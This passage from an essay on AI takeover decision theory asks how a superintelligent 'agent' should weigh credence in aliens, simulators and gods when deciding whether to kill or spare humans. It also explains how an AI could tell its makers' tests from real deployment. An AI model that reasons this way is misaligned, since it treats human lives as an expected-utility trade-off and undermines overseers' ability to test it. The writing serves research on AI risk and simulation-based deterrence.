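The coin comparison is doubtful, though, because someone would have seen the coin land tails, while nobody would have seen a universe without observers. People who disagree about the self-indication assumption are divided over the same kind of question, which is whether an agent's own existence counts as evidence in this way. An agent that has not settled the question should put its credence somewhere between the two results. The choice affects its credence about the galaxy much less than its credence about the observable universe, and a civilization far outside the galaxy will not reach the agent soon.

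### Searches for signals and waste heat

Radio silence is weaker evidence than it may seem. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model planets that pass at random from no life to primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age," sometimes falling back a stage. We can receive a planet's signals only if its Space Age overlaps with our own 65 or so years of listening, after allowing for the signal's travel time. Even if habitable planets are common, the median chance that we would have received something by now is under 0.42 across a wide range of assumptions. It is under 0.06 if planets typically take about as long as Earth did, roughly 4.5 billion years, to reach a Space Age. If the agent used 0.42 in place of the 0.9 in the first example, its credence would fall only from 10 percent to about 6 percent, and with 0.06 it would fall to 9.5 percent. *Quantifying the Fermi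 paradox via passive SETI* (2025) gives a general method for this kind of inference, using a failed search for signals to set limits on the factors of the Drake equation.

Waste heat is harder to conceal than radio signals. A civilization that captures starlight with Dyson spheres, which are swarms of orbiting collectors, must release that energy as heat, and a galaxy full of them would glow in the infrared. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used infrared measurements of 19,617 nearby galaxies to calculate the most waste heat each could be producing. If a signal would be visible in any of *N* galaxies but appears in none, the 95 percent upper limit on the fraction of galaxies with that signal is about 3/*N*. They conclude that at most 0.016 percent of nearby galaxies could be turning an amount of starlight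 equal to 21 percent or more of the Milky Way's into heat at around room temperature.

That limit is less secure than its precision suggests. About 5 percent of the galaxies were too bright in the infrared for the measurements to exclude so much waste heat, and the calculation omits them from *N*, even though any galaxy that contained such a civilization would be among them. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, also object that the method does not separate waste heat from the light of stars, dust and black holes, so it could never identify a candidate.

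Curtis and colleagues modelled all of these sources together for 129 galaxies. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to the data, and in galaxies that no longer form stars they could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. With the real data, a model with a swarm did not fit any of the 129 galaxies better than a model without one. They conclude that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies contain swarms that use a quarter of the starlight. This limit is much weaker than Huang and colleagues' because the sample is so small, but it comes from a search that would have detected such swarms.

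All of this counts mainly against civilizations that give off warm waste heat. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a civilization short of building material would still give off fairly warm heat, but one that wants to make its energy last over cosmic time would compute at much lower temperatures. Its waste heat would appear at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio, which infrared surveys do not cover. Curtis and colleagues describe a search in which the astronomer Brian Lacki looked at about three million galaxies and found none completely enclosed in shells just warmer than the cosmic microwave background. But a civilization that used only part of a galaxy's light and computed at low temperatures could have escaped both kinds of search.

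### Civilizations that expand too fast to see

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021) argue that the sky could look empty to us even if alien civilizations already fill nearly half the universe. They start from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. If advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all is proportional to the available time raised to the power of the number of steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. Small stars last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should arise around them in the distant future. They calculate that over 99 percent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three of these unlikely steps and no planet stays habitable for more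 than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline set by "loud" civilizations, which expand quickly, last a long time, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Observers who see an unaltered sky must therefore have appeared before loud civilizations reached them. Hanson and colleagues fit this model to the date humanity appeared and to the hard steps in Earth's history, and estimate that loud civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe. They also estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

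A civilization expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive shortly after the first light from its expansion. If it started 100 million light years away and expanded at 90 percent of the speed of light, its light would reach us after 100 million years and its ships after 111 million. Anyone here could see the expansion and still be free of it for only 11 million years. At 99 percent of the speed of light, that period shrinks to about a million years. Most observers would therefore see an empty sky even if fast expanders exist, so seeing one hardly lowers the credence that they do.

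The estimate depends heavily on a single data point, because Hanson and colleagues take the present date as typical of the dates at which loud civilizations begin. They also assume that such civilizations do arise. Our early date could have other explanations, such as planets around small stars rarely being habitable. Their model also implies that our galaxy is probably empty, as Sandberg and colleagues concluded. Hanson and colleagues calculate that even one other quiet civilization would have existed here only if the chance of a quiet civilization becoming loud were below about one in 10,000.

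*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion has to be visible. If machines could spread between stars without changing how a galaxy looks, the lack of a visible frontier would be only weak evidence that no one is expanding. The paper recommends looking for small artifacts nearby, for example in images of the Moon's surface, and notes that few people have done so. An inconspicuous machine in the Solar System would matter more to the agent than a civilization far away.

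### What greater intelligence adds

A superintelligence could do much better surveys than these. Curtis and colleagues say about ten million galaxies already have archived infrared measurements suitable for their method, and a superintelligence could analyse them all soon after gaining access to the data. It could then build larger telescopes, cover the submillimetre range and search the Moon and asteroids for artifacts.

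Better science could change an agent's credence in other civilizations more than better telescopes could. The greatest uncertainty in the Drake equation is how easily life begins, which is a question of chemistry. Sandberg and colleagues find that even with every other factor at its most optimistic value, this uncertainty leaves a 41 percent chance that there is no other civilization in the galaxy. An agent that could calculate how often life arises might therefore settle most of the question without looking at the sky.

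Greater understanding can also reverse an earlier update. The agent in the first example lowered its credence to 1.1 percent because it expected a nearby civilization to leave visible traces with probability 0.9. Suppose it later designs the best computers it can, finds that they run very cold, and concludes that its survey had only a 0.1 probability of detecting a mature civilization. The same empty survey now supports a credence of 9 percent, because it would probably have been empty even if a civilization were there. A superintelligence could correct such mistakes better than humans can because it would know more about what advanced technology looks like.

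However intelligent the agent is, it cannot receive light from a galaxy sooner than physics allows, and some regions are so distant that their light will never reach it. It also cannot tell apart two hypotheses that imply exactly the same observations. If a stronger being controls what the agent's instruments record, better instruments will only show the agent more of what that being wants it to see.

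### Whether an older intelligence would be stronger

Older intelligences, if they exist, count as more powerful beings only if they could outmatch the agent. *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, an essay circulating online by 2017, argues that they could. It addresses a new superintelligence, which it calls Beta Omega. If Beta Omega can exist, the essay argues, others probably came before it, since it has no reason to think it is the first anywhere. The earliest, Alpha Omega, has had the most time to grow and so is the most likely to dominate. The essay adds that Alpha Omega must be friendly to humans, because it has let them live, and that Beta Omega would be wise to adopt Alpha Omega's goals.

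A reader objected in the comments that nothing in our surroundings shows a superintelligence at work, so either none dominates this region or the one that does is at best indifferent to us. Being first in one region also does not give a civilization control everywhere. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that started a billion years ago cannot have reached anything more than a billion light years from its origin. In a large universe, many civilizations could each be the oldest in their own region. The essay mentions time travel as a way for Alpha Omega to have been everywhere from the beginning, but gives no evidence that it is possible.

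If technology has a limit, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, older civilizations may have no lasting advantage over younger ones. In *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* they compare the speed of human technological progress with the time needed to cross between galaxies, and they expect those who meet among the stars to be "somewhat evenly matched." This seems right if the agent needs 10,000 years to reach the limit and the nearest older civilization is 100 million light years away, because once both have reached the limit, the older one can't get further ahead even with an extra billion years of research.

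However, the agent would decide what to do about humans early in its existence, when it is furthest from any limit. An old probe waiting quietly in the Solar System would then face an opponent with the industry of one planet. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not cover this case, because they apply it to intelligences that are sufficiently far away. Some discoveries might also require machines the size of a solar system, in which case an agent confined to Earth could not reach the limit by thought alone.

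Two civilizations with equal technology may still have unequal resources. Suppose they start a billion light years apart and both expand at almost the speed of light, ignoring the expansion of space. If one starts 100 million years earlier, they meet when its radius is 550 million light years and the other's is 450 million, so it holds 1.8 times the volume. With a head start of 500 million years, the radii are 750 and 250 million, and it holds 27 times the volume. A head start matters when it is long compared with the time light takes to travel between their starting points. Even then, the larger civilization could not quickly use most of what it holds, since reinforcements from its far side would need more than a billion years to reach the border. Nobody knows whether attack or defence is easier at the limits of technology, so it is unclear whether a 27-fold advantage in territory would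 decide a war.

The ceiling argument also applies only to beings under the same physical laws as the agent, so it does not cover simulators or gods. As a fallback, *The Alpha Omega Theorem* suggests that Beta Omega may be running inside Alpha Omega's simulation, but then Alpha Omega would be stronger because it runs the simulation, and its age would not matter. An agent that accepts the ceiling should therefore lower its credence that distant older intelligences could overpower it, and leave its credence in the other classes unchanged.

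### Divine hiddenness

Some philosophers treat the absence of clear signs of God much like the absence of aliens. The philosopher J. L. Schellenberg set out the best-known version in *Divine Hiddenness and Human Reason* (1993). He argues that a perfectly loving God would always be open to a relationship with any person capable of one, and that such a relationship requires believing that God exists. So if such a God existed, everyone who didn't resist would believe. But some people don't believe even though they aren't resisting, including people who have sincerely looked for God and people whose cultures had no such idea. Schellenberg concludes that no perfectly loving God exists.

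Swinburne replies that God has a reason to stay partly hidden. If God's existence were obvious, people would be so strongly motivated to behave well that they would hardly have a free choice between good and evil. Schellenberg answers that many people who are certain of God's existence still do wrong, so certainty does not seem to remove the choice. That answer weakens Swinburne's reply without refuting it, since believers might do wrong much less often if God were plainly observable.

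The agent can treat Swinburne's reply as it treated a blind spot in its telescopes. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.05 in a perfectly loving God. It thinks sincere unbelief would have a probability of 0.2 if such a God existed and had no reason to hide, and 1 if no such God existed. If it assumes that God would have no reason to hide, the existence of sincere unbelievers lowers its credence to about 0.01. If it instead gives a probability of 0.5 to God having a good reason to hide, and 1 to sincere unbelief in that case, the probability of sincere unbelief if God exists rises to 0.6, and its credence falls only to about 0.03.

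Theists sometimes suspect that unbelievers are resisting God without knowing it, and humans have no reliable way to check. A superintelligence that could inspect its own reasoning might establish that it had searched for God without bias and still did not believe. This would be another case of the kind Schellenberg describes, if a loving God would want a relationship with an artificial mind.

Hiddenness should lower the agent's credence almost exclusively in gods who care about individual people, and those are the gods most likely to object if the agent harms humanity. It is no evidence against a god who has no interest in being known, such as the creator in deism, who makes the world and then leaves it alone.

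## Whether the agent is itself simulated

Astronomy barely changes the agent's credence in simulators, so the agent has to set that credence by estimating what fraction of agents in its position are simulated. Philosophers have mostly applied this reasoning to humans, and it needs some changes before it fits an AI.

### The fraction of simulated observers

In *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a brain in enough detail. He estimates that simulating the mental life of every human so far would take very roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could finish this "ancestor-simulation" in about a millionth of a second. The simulation needs so little computation because simulators can leave out most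 of the universe, including the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, and can fill in what an electron microscope shows only when someone looks.

The share of people who are simulated then depends on four quantities:

- *f*ₚ, the fraction of civilizations at our level that go on to acquire most of the technology that physics allows
- *f*ᵢ, the fraction of those advanced civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations
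- *N*, the average number of ancestor-simulations that each interested civilization runs
- *H*, the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes advanced

An average civilization has *H* unsimulated early inhabitants and accounts for *f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* × *H* simulated ones. Dividing the simulated people by all the people makes *H* cancel out:

simulated fraction = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*NH* ÷ (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*NH* + *H*) = *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* ÷ (*f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* + 1)

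Suppose a tenth of civilizations become advanced, a tenth of those run ancestor-simulations, and each of these runs 900. Then *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 900 = 9. There are nine simulated histories for each original, so the simulated fraction is 0.9. If each of the civilizations running simulations ran a million, the fraction would be 0.9999.

Bostrom expects *N* to be enormous, so the fraction can be far below 1 only if *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is almost zero. He concludes that almost no civilization becomes advanced, or almost no advanced civilization wants to run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among these three possibilities. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

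The formula relies on averages, which can mislead. Carlsmith's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), describes two civilizations. One has 10 early inhabitants and simulates its history 1,000 times, and the other has a billion and simulates nothing. The formula puts the simulated fraction at 500/501, but only 10,000 of about a billion people are simulated, or one in 100,000. An agent should therefore compare the numbers of simulated and unsimulated observers directly if it can.

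Bostrom uses a further rule, the bland indifference principle, to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to a credence that you are. If you know that 90 percent of observers with broadly similar experiences are simulated, and you don't know which group you are in, your credence that you are simulated should be 0.9. He compares this to knowing that 90 percent of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. Until you take a genetic test, you should be 90 percent confident that you carry it, even though the carriers all lead different lives. Betting supports the same answer, because if everyone bet on being simulated, nine out of ten would win.

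### Two rules about one's own existence

In practice the agent does not know what fraction of agents like it are simulated. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to a world with one original agent and no copies, and 0.5 to a world with one original and nine simulated copies. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent's own existence should change those probabilities.

Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if it were randomly chosen from the actual observers in some group, called the reference class. If the class contains only agents in exactly its position, a random member is certain to be in that position in either world, so each world keeps its probability of 0.5. The agent's credence in being simulated is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

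Under the self-indication assumption, the agent reasons as if it were randomly selected from all the observers who might have existed. A world with ten agents in its position therefore gets ten times the weight of a world with one. Suppose the two worlds start out equally likely, and that nine of the ten agents in the larger world are simulated copies, while the only agent in the smaller world is not simulated. The probability of the larger world then rises from 1/2 to 10/11, and the agent's credence that it is simulated is 10/11 × 0.9, or about 0.82.

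The self-sampling result depends on the reference class. Suppose each world also contains 90 humans who know they are not simulated, and the agent includes them in the class. A random member is then in the agent's position with probability 1/91 in the world without copies and 10/100 in the world with copies. This favours the world with copies by 9.1 to 1, and the credence in being simulated rises to 0.81. There is no agreed way to choose the class, and an AI could include humans, simpler AI systems, or only other superintelligences.

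| Rule | Credence in being simulated, if there might be 9 copies | If there might be 999,999 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, only agents in this position | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Self-sampling, including the 90 humans | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Self-indication | 0.82 | 0.999998 |

Under narrow self-sampling, the agent's credence in being simulated cannot exceed its initial credence that the simulations exist. Under self-indication, enough copies can outweigh almost any initial doubt. If the agent's initial credence in a world with a million agents in its position were 0.001, self-indication would raise it to 0.999. An agent with a credence of 0.2 in self-indication would therefore have a credence of about 0.2 in being simulated, even if narrow self-sampling implied a credence near zero.

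Carlsmith prefers self-indication to self-sampling but is cautious about applying it. Shulman and Xu argue that self-indication favours the hypothesis that a powerful civilization devotes great resources to simulating people at our stage. Carlsmith replies that it would favour stranger hypotheses even more, such as a civilization obsessed with simulating exactly this moment of one person's life. Self-indication also seems to make an agent certain that the universe is infinite, since no finite universe can contain as many observers.

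An infinite universe may contain infinitely many simulated observers and infinitely many unsimulated ones, which leaves the fraction of observers who are simulated undefined. Bostrom suggests imagining a sphere around the computer in base reality that is ultimately running us, calculating the fraction inside it, and taking the limit as the sphere grows. Carlsmith thinks such limits have problems too, and says he does not know how to compare infinite worlds.

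### Carlsmith's objection and his reformulation

Carlsmith also examines the step from our ordinary picture of the world to the conclusion that we are simulated. That picture contains real stars and, in one room, a particular shelf of books. It can also include a future in which our descendants run a billion ancestor-simulations. Their records of the past will be incomplete, so none of the simulated people will see exactly those books, and the low-computation simulations that Bostrom has in mind contain no real stars. Anyone who believes this whole picture knows where they are in it, because only one person in it has those books, and that person is not simulated. The argument for being simulated works only if we trust the part about future computers while doubting the part about stars and books, even though the evidence for the stars is, if anything, better.

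A related objection, similar to Turchin and colleagues' point, is that evidence about computing power inside a simulation may not apply outside it. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the underlying universe permits simulations, and if we are not, we can take the evidence at face value. This reply defends his three-way conclusion but gives no reason to favour the third possibility over the other two.

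Carlsmith thinks a simpler version of the argument avoids both objections. In it, you wake in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. You read on a sign you trust that ten people have woken in such rooms, that nine are simulated, and that each drew a different number from 1 to 10 at random. Nobody else has a 3, but having it doesn't show that you are the unsimulated person, because each simulated person was as likely to draw it as the unsimulated one. Carlsmith thinks the books are like the number, because before you look at your shelf, those titles are no more likely to be on an unsimulated shelf than on a simulated one.

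An observer therefore cannot be confident both that nearly everyone in a similar position is simulated and that it is not simulated itself. If it gives a credence of 0.2 to a world with 999,999 simulated observers for each original, only a millionth of that credence, or one in five million, can go to being an original there. It must either accept a credence of almost 0.2 in being simulated or lower its credence that such a world exists.

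This version constrains how the two credences fit together but not how large they are. An observer that began very sure it was unsimulated could satisfy the constraint by concluding that simulations are rare. However, the simulated observers need not be much like the observer. Carlsmith argues that a human cannot be confident of being unsimulated in a world where nearly everyone with experiences of an early civilization is a simulated squid-person with tentacle arms. If he is right, simulated AIs with different code and developers can still count towards an AI's credence that it is simulated.

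### What is different for an AI

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that some AI agents can clearly be simulated, even if one doubts that a conscious human could be. Developers routinely test simple programs in simulated environments that the programs cannot distinguish from real use. An AI perceives its surroundings through a stream of bits, and in principle a developer can supply the same bits from a simulated environment. Such an AI could know everything about the world, including how many simulations its developers run, and still not know whether it was in one of them.

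Kovarik and colleagues construct a case in which an AI can calculate the credence exactly. Before two programs each decide whether to cooperate, a device shows them a simulation of themselves facing the same decision. The simulated programs first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. Each new simulation has a 1 percent chance of not starting, so the chain eventually ends. Only the decisions at the top level have real consequences. When deciding, a program should assign a probability of 0.01 to being at the top level and 0.99 to being simulated. Self-indication gives this answer, and so does self-sampling with the narrowest reference class, because programs at different levels have watched different numbers of simulations and so are never in exactly the same position.

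The programs in this case are easy to simulate because they barely interact with the outside world. Kovarik and colleagues compare a program that only outputs the size of a charitable donation with one that must send the money from its owner's online bank account. To fool the second program, the simulators would have to imitate the bank's systems. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that simulating a program gets sharply harder as it interacts more with the world. A superintelligence about to take control of Earth would interact with almost everything on it.

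Simulators might also have more reason to simulate a superintelligence than a human. Bostrom suggests that exceptional people have extra reason to suspect they are simulated, since simulators may find them more interesting than average people and may simulate only them in detail. The first superintelligence on a planet would be more consequential than any human. A civilization that wanted to predict how AIs elsewhere behave could simulate thousands of them at the moment they gain power and skip most of the earlier history. The agent should therefore ask what share of superintelligences at that moment are simulated. That share could be much higher than the share of humans who are simulated.

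### Signs of base reality

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think developers could keep a capable AI uncertain about whether it was simulated once it was acting in the real world. In *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* they list signs by which it could recognize base reality. The real world is vast and detailed, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws are simple, unlike those of a video game with an AI added. The AI's origin also makes sense there, since evolved primates could build an AI under our physical laws, whereas nothing in the game *Minecraft* could.

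The most distinctive sign of a simulation built by developers is how the world responds to superhuman acts. Suppose the AI uses its full intelligence to make a trade on the stock market, and over the next day people make a billion trades in response. Developers could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but not a billion that each reflect human-level thought about what the AI did.

These signs are strong evidence against a simulation run by the AI's makers, the case Yudkowsky and Soares mainly address, but much weaker evidence against one run by a far more advanced civilization.

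| Sign | Against a simulation by the AI's makers | Against a simulation by a far more advanced civilization |
|---|---|---|
| The world is vast and detailed | Strong, because the makers' computers are a tiny part of the world they would have to imitate | Weak, because the simulators need detail only where the agent looks |
| The laws are simple | Fairly strong, because an artificial environment tends to need special rules | Very weak, because the simulators could run or imitate simple laws |
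| The world explains the AI's origin | Fairly strong, because the makers would have to invent a consistent history that leads to the AI | Very weak, because an ancestor-simulation includes the invention of AI |
| People respond intelligently to superhuman acts | Strong, because the makers cannot run a billion human minds | Very weak, because the simulators can |

By the estimates Bostrom uses, running a billion human minds takes between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations per second. No AI company has that much computing power today, but a planet-sized computer could do it with at most one part in 10¹⁶ of its computing power.

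The agent should therefore keep separate credences in being tested by its makers and in being simulated by an advanced civilization. Suppose its makers run nine realistic tests for every real deployment, so it begins with a credence of 0.9 that it is in a test. It makes its trade and sees the intelligent response, which it thinks its makers could fake only one time in 10,000. The odds that it is in a test fall from 9:1 to 9:10,000, a credence of about 0.0009. If an advanced civilization would produce the same response every time, the trade does not count against being in that civilization's simulation.

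Physicists have also proposed experiments to look for evidence of a simulation. Beane, Davoudi and Savage suggested in 2014 that a simulation that divided space into a regular grid might leave a pattern in the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use such a crude method. Even if they did, they could falsify the instrument readings, edit the memories of anyone who noticed, or rerun the simulation from an earlier point. Finding no pattern should therefore barely lower the agent's credence that it is simulated. A positive sign, such as a window appearing in mid-air with a message that the world is a simulation, could raise that credence a great deal.

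### The entropy objection

Simulators who want a simulated AI to match a real one have to guess what the real one is like. In the 2024 dispute that revived Nelson's scheme, David Matolcsi argued that our descendants could influence a victorious AI by simulating AIs like it. Soares raised the guessing problem in reply, arguing that there are too many possible AIs for this to work.

Soares's argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, with *N* bits corresponding to 2ᴺ equally likely possibilities. Accidents of history affect who builds an AI, when, and what its code contains, so there might be, say, 100 bits of entropy, or 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely AIs. The chance that any one simulation contains a particular one is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so simulators would have to run around 10³⁰ simulations to have a good chance of including it. He concluded that each AI should be exponentially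 confident that it is not in a simulation.

Matolcsi answered that the AI's unsimulated existence was just as improbable in advance. If 2¹⁰⁰ AIs could arise, the chance that real history would produce this one was also 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the factor cancels out. In his example, evolved life builds a friendly AI in half of all quantum branches, and each friendly AI later runs two simulations of a world where an AI takes over. In the other half, an AI really takes over. There are two simulated takeover AIs for each real one, so a takeover AI that knows only these facts should assign a credence of 2/3 to being simulated. It then learns the strength of gravity on its planet, the number of eyes its makers have, and the name of the person who built it. If it cannot tell simulated histories from real ones, each detail is equally likely in a simulation and in reality, so its credence stays at 2/3.

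Both arguments fit one formula:

odds of being simulated = *r* × (*Q* ÷ *P*)

Here *r* is the average number of simulated AIs for each real one, *Q* is the probability that a given simulation contains this particular AI, and *P* is the probability that a given real history produces it. In Matolcsi's example *r* is 2 and *Q* equals *P*, so the odds that the AI is simulated are 2 to 1. The total number of possible AIs makes no difference. But if the simulators' guesses do not match what real history produces, *Q* may be much smaller than *P*.

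Soares argued that they would not match. He compared the simulators to someone trying to guess the positions of gas molecules that began in one corner of a box and have since spread out. The molecules' starting positions limit where they can be now, so the real gas could have reached almost none of the plausible arrangements that someone might invent. He thought that simulators who wanted only histories that could really occur would likewise have to start from the Big Bang.

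Suppose real history could produce 2¹⁰⁰ AIs, but the simulators choose at random among 2¹³⁰ AIs that look plausible to them, including all of those 2¹⁰⁰. For any AI that could really arise, the probability that the simulators choose it (*Q*) is 2³⁰, or about a billion, times smaller than the probability that real history produces it (*P*). With two simulations for each real AI, its credence in being simulated should fall from 2/3 to about two in a billion.

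But the AI can reason this way only if it knows that its own history could really occur, and checking that might require calculating the history of the universe. Nearly all the simulated AIs have histories that could not have occurred, and if they cannot check either, they will all wrongly conclude that they are real. An AI that cannot tell which group it is in should go back to odds of 2 to 1. Soares thought an AI could still assume that its past was orderly, because that is by far the simplest explanation of what it sees, though he admitted that this step felt like an inelegant hack. He also noted that the imaginary AIs this assumption would mislead do not exist, but that is true only of AIs that nobody runs, and simulated AIs are being run.

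The universal prior seems to give Soares a way around this difficulty. A program that reproduces an unsimulated AI's observations has to describe the laws of physics and then locate the AI, including its quantum branch. A program for a simulated AI has to describe the same laws, locate a civilization that runs simulations, and then pick out one simulation. Another participant in the dispute argued that the second program must take more bits, and Soares agreed. But Matolcsi thought that pointing to a server on a distant planet took about as many bits as pointing to the AI's location on Earth.

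The agent has to add up the weights of all the programs that fit its observations, which supports Matolcsi's argument. Simulators probably live later in cosmic history, when there are more quantum branches and specifying any one branch takes more bits. Each extra bit halves the weight of a branch, but the number of branches also doubles, so the total weight of the branches with simulations need not shrink. Two penalties remain. One is any fixed number of bits needed to specify that the observations come from inside a simulation, and the other is the mismatch between *Q* and *P*. If the first penalty were 20 bits, a million simulations for each real AI would make up for it, which is not many for a civilization with planet-sized computers. A mismatch of 100 bits would require 10³⁰ simulations for each real AI.

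The entropy objection is therefore strong when simulators need to imitate the products of real history closely and the agent can tell if they fail, but weak when the agent cannot tell. A superintelligence would be better than a human at detecting such failures. Suppose it finds a test that half of all impossible histories would fail, and its own history passes. If nearly all simulated histories are impossible, passing doubles the odds that it is real, and passing 20 independent tests of this kind would multiply those odds by about a million. However, more capable simulators could run the same tests first and discard any history that failed.

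### How the credence should change as the agent grows

As the agent becomes more capable, it should quickly lower its credence that its makers are simulating it. It can take actions that they could not have anticipated, and a few intelligent responses to those actions, like the one in the stock market, are enough to make such a simulation very improbable.

Its credence that an advanced civilization is simulating it may rise at first. Bostrom notes that evidence against the first two of his three possibilities is evidence for the third. If our civilization came close to technological maturity without meeting any serious danger, it would be less likely that nearly all civilizations die out first. A superintelligence might also discover that planet-sized computers are practical, and that it would like to simulate other young AIs to predict them. Suppose it had estimated *f*ₚ and *f*ᵢ at 0.01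 each and *N* at 1,000, which gives a simulated fraction of 0.09. If it then raises *f*ₚ to 0.5 and *f*ᵢ to 0.1, the fraction becomes 0.98.

Further growth should eventually lower this credence too, because a growing agent takes more computing power to simulate. Bostrom observes that simulators cannot make up the results of computers inside the simulation, since the inhabitants can check those results independently. If the agent builds a huge computer and uses it to solve problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, the simulators generally have to do that computation themselves. He expects they might limit the computing power of simulated civilizations, or end a simulation once it required too much, in which case most simulated civilizations would never run simulations of their own.

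Suppose the agent assigns a credence of 0.3 to being in a simulation run by an advanced civilization, and thinks that such simulators would let only one agent in 1,000 build a working planet-sized computer. If it builds one, its credence falls to about 0.0004. But the simulators could edit the agent so that it merely believed the computer worked. If it thinks they would do this one time in 100, its credence falls only to about 0.005, and building more computers would hardly lower it further. Simulators whose own universe allows much more computation might also have no reason to stop the agent from building them.

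The agent would not have this evidence when it first decided what to do about humans, so its credence in advanced simulators could still be high. Building a computer with the mass of a planet might mean taking Earth apart.

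## Deciding whether the credence changes any act

Whether the agent's credence in more powerful beings should change what it does about humans depends on how such a being would respond, how much the agent could lose, and how much it would give up by sparing humans.

### A threshold for restraint

Suppose the agent can either take over Earth in a way that kills humans, or spare them at some cost to itself. Five numbers then matter:

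- *p*, its credence that a being exists that could punish it
- *q*₁, the probability that this being would punish it for killing humans
- *q*₂, the probability that this being would punish it for sparing them
- *L*, what it would lose if punished
- *G*, what it gains by killing humans if nobody punishes it

Killing humans has an expected utility of *G* − *pq*₁*L*, and sparing them has an expected utility of −*pq*₂*L*. Sparing them is therefore better when

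*p* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *L* > *G*

All of these numbers are finite here, because unlimited stakes need a different treatment.

Suppose the agent values its whole future at 1 and the being would take all of it, so *L* is 1. Let *G* be 10⁻¹⁰ and *p* be 10⁻³. If *q*₁ exceeds *q*₂ by 10⁻³, the left side is 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times *G*, so the agent spares humans. If *q*₁ exceeds *q*₂ by only 10⁻⁸, the left side is 10⁻¹¹, a tenth of *G*, and the agent kills them. The break-even difference is 10⁻⁷. Doubling or halving *p* would not change either decision, so an agent in this position has more to gain from studying what a being would want than from refining its credence that the being exists.

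Josef Habdank gives a simpler form of the condition in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, where he writes that a harmful plan is irrational when *pqL* is greater than *G*. Here *p* is the AI's credence in his Simulation Theology, and *q* is the probability that the plan leads the simulator to intervene or end the simulation. His formula has no *q*₂ because the simulator in his doctrine wants humanity to flourish and would never punish an AI for sparing it. But *p* must then be lower than the agent's credence in simulators of any kind, because it covers only one detailed doctrine, and the formula leaves out how other simulators would react.

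Habdank adds that the AI cannot estimate *q*, because it cannot see how much harm the simulator will tolerate. Since *L* is large, he thinks even a moderate credence can make caution the only rational choice. But the AI still has to act on some value of *q*, and the simulator's limit could be high even though the AI cannot see it. As he acknowledges, if his premise is true, the simulator has already tolerated all the harm in human history. The AI could take this as evidence that the simulator tolerates a great deal, although his simulator values humanity, and none of that harm ended it.

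### What it costs to spare humans

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An agent that could capture all of that light could leave Earth its share and lose less than a billionth of its energy. If it planned to settle a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the fraction lost would be about 100 billion times smaller. Because the agent would lose so little, some people think that even a tiny credence in a protective being should be enough to save us.

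However, sparing humans would deprive the AI of more than sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that the resources humans control would be very useful to the AI at the start of its expansion, when it has little else. A reply to *Alignment by default*, an online post about whether the simulation hypothesis might lead an AI to spare us, lists further drawbacks. Surviving humans might fight back by building a rival AI. Working around them might also delay the AI's construction projects, leaving the AI exposed for longer to hostile aliens or a nearby supernova.

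These risks can easily matter more to the agent than the sunlight. If sparing humans adds one in a million to the chance that the agent loses everything, *G* is about 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. With *p* still at 10⁻³, *q*₁ must now exceed *q*₂ by 10⁻³ for sparing them to break even. The agent could reduce the risk by letting humans live but preventing them from building another AI, so *G* should be calculated for whichever way of sparing them loses the agent the least. According to the same reply, these extra losses disappear if the AI can quickly take complete control of the solar system, so a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare us.

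### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would gain so much if God exists and lose so little if not. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could argue the same way. Someone who worships one god may offend another, and the philosopher Michael Martin imagined a perverse god who punishes believers and rewards everyone else. This many-gods objection works just as well against a large finite reward as against the infinite one Pascal promised. If each god who would reward an act has an equally probable counterpart who would punish it, *q*₁ equals *q*₂ and the wager gives no reason to choose or avoid the act.

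Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same objection to a superintelligence by imagining an alien who would be upset if an AI let humans live.

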